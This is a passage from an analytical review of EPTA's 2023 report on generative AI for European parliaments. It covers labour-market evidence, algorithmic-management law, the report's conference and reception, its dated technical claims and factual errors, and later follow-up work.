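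POST also cited a 2021 study that found at least 178,000 potentially unfilled jobs for data specialists, while British universities were unlikely to produce more than 10,000 data scientists a year. The Dutch contribution described an acute lack of public-sector staff, and the Japanese one described Japan's earlier expectation that AI and robots would make up for an ageing population. A technology that replaces labour can look like a solution in these countries, but the workers it displaces may not have the skills to fill the vacancies, as when illustrators lose their jobs and the shortage is of nurses.

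Only Lithuania's contribution gave an early assessment of generative AI's effect on the labour market. It said that, nine months after the technology reached the public, "no drastic changes have taken place in the labour market", but cited no data. It also reported that MPs saw a real threat of "digital unemployment", and that women's jobs were thought to be more than twice as susceptible to automation as men's.

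The best evidence that the effect stayed small comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of pay and hours. Many workers used chatbots, but two years after ChatGPT's release they found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and they ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

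American evidence suggests the opposite, at least for young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to follow employment by age and occupation. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

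AI may not be the only cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, and technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, so some exposed occupations, such as programming, might have shrunk without AI. The age pattern in the payroll data is harder to explain by these factors, although the data cover one country. The Lithuanian authors were probably right about the first nine months, but nine months was too short to reveal a slow fall in hiring.

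If the American pattern is largely due to AI, EPTA's summary also has a gap. The editors worried about people who lose their jobs and might need retraining to move elsewhere, but retraining at work does little for a graduate who never gets a first job. The customer-service study would also be less reassuring. An assistant that makes novices much more productive helps those a company employs, but the company may then need fewer of them.

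### Algorithmic management

Algorithmic management is the use of software to recruit, schedule, monitor, rate or dismiss workers. The Greek contribution describes its use from recruitment to dismissal. During recruitment, an algorithm sorts CVs, decides who gets an interview and may propose a salary. After hiring, the software records each employee's productivity, movements and ratings from superiors and customers, and the company uses the results to set bonuses and promotions. Bad ratings can eventually lead to dismissal, and employees often have no way to contest them.

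Customer ratings are a particular problem because they look objective. If some customers rate foreign drivers lower, perhaps unconsciously, the software turns their prejudice into a low score. The company may then dismiss a driver even though no manager intended to discriminate.

The Greek office relied first on Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, which it said bars employers from basing any decision exclusively on automated processing. The article is weaker than that because it covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects and has exceptions, including for decisions necessary for a contract and for people who give explicit consent. It also leaves room for a manager to approve every automated recommendation without much thought.

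Article 9 of Greek Law 4961/2022 requires companies that use AI in decisions about hiring, working conditions or evaluation to give each employee clear information before first using the system. This must include at least the parameters behind the decision. The companies must also ensure equal treatment.

Changes to Portugal's Labour Code in April 2023 also gave workers' committees a right to information about the parameters, criteria, rules and instructions of AI systems that affect hiring, job retention, working conditions or monitoring. A parallel change concerns trade unions. The Portuguese authors noted that the right helps only if a committee can recognise that such a system is in use. They also read Article 3 of the Code as forbidding dismissal by algorithm, but that reading goes too far. The article limits how collective agreements may depart from the law, and the 2023 change added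 AI to the subjects on which agreements may depart from it only in workers' favour.

In the UK, a House of Commons committee went further in a 2023 report. It recommended a right to notification and consultation where technology would put workers under surveillance or significantly change their jobs. Consultation would let workers argue against a system as well as learn how it works. The committee also recommended that businesses assess the impact of new technology, and called for an enforceable code of practice on surveillance at work. The government did not initially plan to legislate on AI.

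Much of this material concerns older scoring and scheduling software, and the Greek contribution never mentions generative AI. EPTA's editors blurred the difference when they wrote that the gig economy had shown how "generative AI" can degrade working conditions. Their examples were impossible schedules, opaque ratings and bonuses that few workers can reach. These harms are real but aren't evidence about generative AI, because delivery and ride-hailing platforms were using such systems years before ChatGPT. The editors' point about the poorly paid people who label training data, many of them in the global south, is more closely connected to the new models.

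The older cases still matter, because the laws cover AI systems in general and would apply to a language model that ranks job applicants. But the laws may be harder to enforce when an employer uses such a model. An employer can list the factors in a conventional scoring system and state how much each one counts. A large language model has billions of numerical parameters, and the editors warned that such systems have very little capacity to explain their output. An employer could disclose the instructions given to the model and still be unable to explain why it ranked one candidate above another. The report had the material for this argument in two places but did not connect them. The argument would have been a stronger reason to treat generative AI as a new problem at work than the examples from the gig economy. It is also directly relevant to the AI Act, which treats employment, like education,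 as a high-risk area.

### Health

In medicine, the editors hoped that AI would help doctors with diagnosis and treatment, and draft radiology reports, patient notes and discharge reports. MPs welcomed the prospect of better diagnoses, but feared for patients' data and insisted that here too a person make the final decision. An Austrian MP wanted the treating physician to keep ultimate responsibility, and a German MP said there must always be a way to "overrule" the AI. The editors recognised that leaving the decision to doctors might not be enough, because AI could speed up the work so much that doctors no longer have time to form their own judgement. They also expected better diagnosis to raise costs, since hospitals would find more illnesses to treat.

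## How was the report presented and received, and was its picture of the technology right?

EPTA presented the report on 9 October 2023 at its annual conference in the Catalan parliament. EPTA (2023) had announced the conference by asking whether generative AI was a promise or a peril for democracies, "or even for human existence". After an opening speech, the programme covered the same four subjects as the report's executive summary.

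| Subject | Chair | Speakers on the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Wolfgang Hiller, European Parliament | Karina Gibert, Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya; Jérôme Duberry, Albert Hirschman Center on Democracy; a Swedish MP, to be confirmed |
| Health | Nicklas Bang Bådum, Danish Board of Technology | Paula Petrone, ISGlobal; José Ibeas, Parc Taulí University Hospital |
| Education | Steffen Albrecht, TAB | Carles Sierra, Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (CSIC); Enkelejda Kasneci, Technical University of Munich |
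| Work | Ferran Domínguez, Parliament of Catalonia | Virginia Dignum, Umeå University |

Bådum, Albrecht and Domínguez had also edited the report. All seven named speakers worked at universities, research institutes or hospitals, four of them in or near Barcelona. EPTA's programme lists nobody from an AI company, a trade union or an employers' association. The only speaker on work, Dignum, specialises in responsible AI rather than labour markets, which left a session about mass unemployment short of relevant expertise. The Swedish place was still open because, as the Swedish secretariat wrote at the end of August, it had not yet found an MP for the meeting.

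### The keynote and the guests

Gary Marcus gave the opening speech, according to TAB's *International Conference on opportunities and risks of generative artificial intelligence* (2023). Marcus, a psychologist and emeritus professor at New York University, founded a machine-learning company that Uber later bought. TAB called him a critic of AI research but did not report his argument.

His argument in Barcelona was probably similar to the ones he made before and after the conference. In an interview, Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), he said that systems built on massive databases do not address the real problem of getting a machine to understand the world, people and the relationships between them. He thought GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, was good at finding correlations in raw data, which he called bottom-up knowledge, but he wanted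 a new kind of AI that would give top-down knowledge equal weight. By May 2025, according to The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), he considered generative AI too flawed to be transformative. If he argued this in Barcelona, the conference opened with a speaker who disagreed with the organisers' description of the technology as "a transformative force".

Four Austrian MPs attended, more than had attended any earlier EPTA meeting, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *AI in Europe* (2023). They belonged to the People's Party, the Freedom Party, the Greens and the liberal NEOS. Only two Austrian MPs had answered EPTA's questionnaire in time. Kai Gehring, who chaired the Bundestag committee responsible for technology assessment, represented Germany together with the parliamentary groups' rapporteurs on the subject.

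The offices' notices list guests and themes but do not record who disagreed with whom. Oficina C's *Annual Conference of the EPTA Network 2023* (2023), from the Spanish parliament's science office, describes a critical discussion without giving anyone's position. Albrecht and Grünwald's *Meeting report* (2024) is a two-page account in the journal TATuP. Both had edited the EPTA report and Albrecht had chaired a session, so they knew the material well but were not independent observers.

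### Publicity and independent responses

Much of what the network published about the report was publicity. Anna Erra i Solà, the president of the Catalan parliament, called it "a roadmap for policymakers and the public in general" in her preface. EPTA (2023) repeated that sentence when it released the report, and TAB repeated it in its conference notice. The University of Barcelona, which is outside the network, advertised the conference in *Conference “generative artificial intelligence”* but did not mention the report.

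None of these notices contains an independent judgement of the report or an example of a parliament using it. They are weak evidence either way, because they were written to announce an event. Evidence of influence would be, for example, a committee paper that cites the report or an MP who changed a motion after reading it, rather than publication or a well-attended conference.

García Higuera described a workshop called "Generative AI: opportunities, risks and challenges", which STOA held on 7 November 2023. Its title is almost the same as that of EPTA's report, but this is not evidence that the report influenced STOA either. STOA had worked on AI since 2016 and the European Parliament was negotiating the AI Act, so STOA had its own reasons to hold the workshop.

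### Truth and explanation

EPTA's editors had as their first reservation that language models produce plausible but not necessarily truthful text, which is still a good warning. Two years later, the German and Austrian assessors Jahnel, Nentwich and colleagues repeated it in *Generative AI in Policy-Oriented Technology Assessment* (2025). They wrote that it is often questionable whether ChatGPT's texts are correct, and that language models can invent passages even when people use them as intended.

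The editors' explanation has aged less well. They wrote that developers aim for "good statistical approximations" to what people could write. That describes the first stage of training, but even in 2023 it left out that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT further on people's ratings of its answers. Developers have since added training on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming tasks. This rewards a model for correct answers to those problems, but it helps less with other kinds of questions.

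The second reservation, opacity, has held up better. The systems can still hardly explain their output, which comes from arithmetic on billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. People can inspect the reasoning that newer models often write out before they answer, but that text may not show what produced the answer.

### Current information and sources

The editors also wrote that a model has no information from after its training and does not link to sources as a search engine does. Both statements are broadly true of a language model on its own, but they did not fully describe the products people used in 2023, because some chatbots could already search the web and add the results to the model's input. Those results let a model use information published after its training without any change to its parameters.

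The report contained hints of this. The French office mentioned Microsoft's Bing Chat, which searched the web, and the Dutch office cited an article called "Why You Shouldn't Trust AI Search Engines". The editors did not discuss either point. By 2025, assessors were considering search tools such as Elicit and SciSpace for their own work. Jahnel and colleagues wrote that such tools could be a useful supplement if they make their sources transparent.

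The editors' worry about sources still applies, though less strongly, because a chatbot can link to a page that does not support its answer, and a reader has to open the page to find out.

### "Very shallow reasoning capabilities"

The Catalan office wrote that language models show "very shallow reasoning capabilities", lack common sense and have not experienced anything. The editors repeated the phrase about reasoning in the section on education. The claim about reasoning has dated more than any other technical claim in the report.

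"Very shallow" is the wrong description of the technology. In July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils that requires full proofs, not just final answers. That was enough for a gold medal, and newer models are considerably stronger.

The Olympiad results also bear on Marcus's argument. In 2024, Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard with the help of a system that wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step by explicit rules. Pairing a language model with Lean looks a little like the combination of bottom-up and top-down knowledge that Marcus wanted. But the 2025 models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without such a checker.

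The Catalan office's judgement was easier to defend in 2023, and its wording left room for change. It wrote that "true AI" had not arrived "(yet)" and that language models might be one component of it. The editors also left room, writing that the systems "still" reasoned shallowly. Jahnel and colleagues were less careful in February 2025. They wrote that people should not expect "abstraction or logical problem-solving" from language models, and cited an article from 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released.

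Mathematical proofs do not show whether the rest of the Catalan office's description is right. A text model still has no body, and whether it could experience anything is a philosophical question that benchmarks cannot resolve.

### Superintelligence as a forecast

The French office, OPECST, made the boldest prediction in the report. It wrote that superintelligence was not a short- or medium-term risk, and that its imminence, "prophesied by several media figures", was "just a fantasy". Superintelligence usually means AI that greatly exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. OPECST thought alarmist visions were making people reject useful technology, and it wanted to calm the debate.

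OPECST did not say how many years it meant by the medium term. If it meant about ten, the period ends in 2033, and experts still disagree about whether superintelligence will arrive by then. OPECST was more careful about the long run, writing only that the threat was uncertain.

OPECST may still turn out to be right about the timing, but it was too certain. A parliament can prepare for a possibility without believing it is likely, as it does for floods and financial crises.

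The report also contained evidence that leading researchers disagreed about the technology. The Catalan office described how three pioneers of deep learning, the method behind generative AI, reacted to ChatGPT. Yoshua Bengio signed the open letter calling for a moratorium, Geoffrey Hinton left Google and warned about misinformation, and Yann LeCun proposed returning to older ideas to overcome the limits of neural networks.

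### Wrong numbers and units

The report made several errors that were easy to check in 2023. The Catalan office wrote that ChatGPT had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-4 had 1.7 trillion. The first figure is the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-3 already had 175 billion, and ChatGPT launched on a successor to it whose size OpenAI did not publish. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size either, so 1.7 trillion was at best an outside estimate. The comparison was also confused, because ChatGPT is an application and paying users could already run it on GPT-4.

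The French office said GPT-4 had "hundreds of billions" of parameters, and the editors left both figures in. The French office also called a model from the French company Mistral "small" because it has 7 billion parameters. This contradicts the Catalan figure for ChatGPT, which would make the Mistral model more than four times the size of ChatGPT.

The executive summary gives the energy used in training as "thousands of megawatts". Megawatts measure the rate of energy use, and thousands of them would be the output of several large power stations. The editors probably meant megawatt-hours, which measure the total energy used. In 2021, David Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 had taken 1,287 megawatt-hours.

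The same page attributes a model's output to "millions of arithmetic operations". A model that uses billions of parameters needs billions of operations for each word or part of a word, so the figure is at least a thousand times too low.

In the health section, the editors presented AlphaFold as a success of generative AI that had "mapped all known proteins". AlphaFold, from Google's DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins and is not a chatbot or a language model. Researchers may still need to confirm its predictions by experiment.

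The error most likely to mislead a legislator is STOA's dating of the Council's position on the AI Act to 2021 instead of 2022, because it makes the member states appear to have agreed on rules for general-purpose AI a year before ChatGPT. The other errors hardly affect the report's policy arguments, but an MP who quoted them in a debate would have been wrong because they relied on an office meant to prevent such mistakes.

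### The 2024 report and the French follow-up

In 2024 the network returned to one of the four subjects with *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*, which has 19 contributions. All 15 countries, regions and parliaments from the 2023 report took part again. Luxembourg, Poland, Spain and the United States joined them, so the new report has the American chapter that the 2023 report lacked.

The Norwegian Board of Technology led the 2024 work and gave all participants the same three topics: political campaigning and public debate, the use of AI in parliaments and the public sector, and democratic control of AI. This makes it easier to compare countries than in 2023, when most offices had picked a single theme and a reader could not compare Greece with Sweden on democracy.

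The editors also reported more events. In April 2024, the Danish People's Party posted a fake video in which the prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, announced the abolition of Christmas and Easter. The Austrian employment service had introduced a chatbot that gave young adults different career advice depending on their gender. In France, a language model that sorts and summarises amendments to legislation had cut a task of six to ten hours to 15 minutes.

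The editors found no systematic use of AI to influence elections and no lasting effect. The offices thought it too early to call the fears exaggerated, because much of the content circulates in closed chats where researchers cannot measure it. They also warned that talk of widespread disinformation could itself damage trust, a risk missing from the 2023 summary.

The technical account was also more careful. The 2024 editors wrote that researchers struggle to predict what the technology can do now or will be able to do later, and that it is uncertain how advanced the systems will become. This is less useful to an MP who wants a clear answer, but it has lasted better than the verdict on shallow reasoning.

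OPECST published the report on generative AI that the French chambers had requested, *ChatGPT, et après ?*, in November 2024.

### Generative AI in the assessors' own work

In the 2023 report, TAB wrote that assessments now had to keep pace with the technology "almost in real time", and that generative AI might help. Jahnel and colleagues, from TAB, the Austrian office and a research institute in Karlsruhe, examined that possibility in their 2025 paper. They began with three criteria for advice to parliaments. It must be relevant to the decision at hand, credible by scientific standards, and legitimate, which requires independence from parties and interest groups.

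They then considered four uses: producing text and images, searching the literature, analysing documents, and generating ideas. A language model could, for example, rewrite a finding for different readers, search publications in languages that nobody in the office can read, or invent typical users of a technology so that assessors can think through what each would need.

Using generative AI in a scientific assessment conflicts mainly with the need for credibility. Jahnel and colleagues wrote that nobody can exactly reproduce or formally explain a model's output, while a scientific assessment should let others trace how its authors reached a conclusion. Neither the Portuguese comparison of two chatbots nor the Lithuanian answer co-written with ChatGPT meets this standard.

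Human review would catch some of these problems. At TAB, rapporteurs from the parliamentary groups comment on each report and approve it by consensus, which Jahnel and colleagues say guarantees neutral results. Consensus does make it hard for one party to slant a report, but the politicians can all overlook the same mistake in a fluent text. Jahnel and colleagues found that existing guidelines call for transparency about the use of AI but do not address technology assessment specifically, so they urged the offices to share their experience and develop recommendations.

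EPTA's members have continued to work on AI. The network's website now lists German projects on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and on AI-assisted processing of legal norms. Its recent policy briefs cover simultaneous interpreting with AI, social scoring by the state, and data centres in space.
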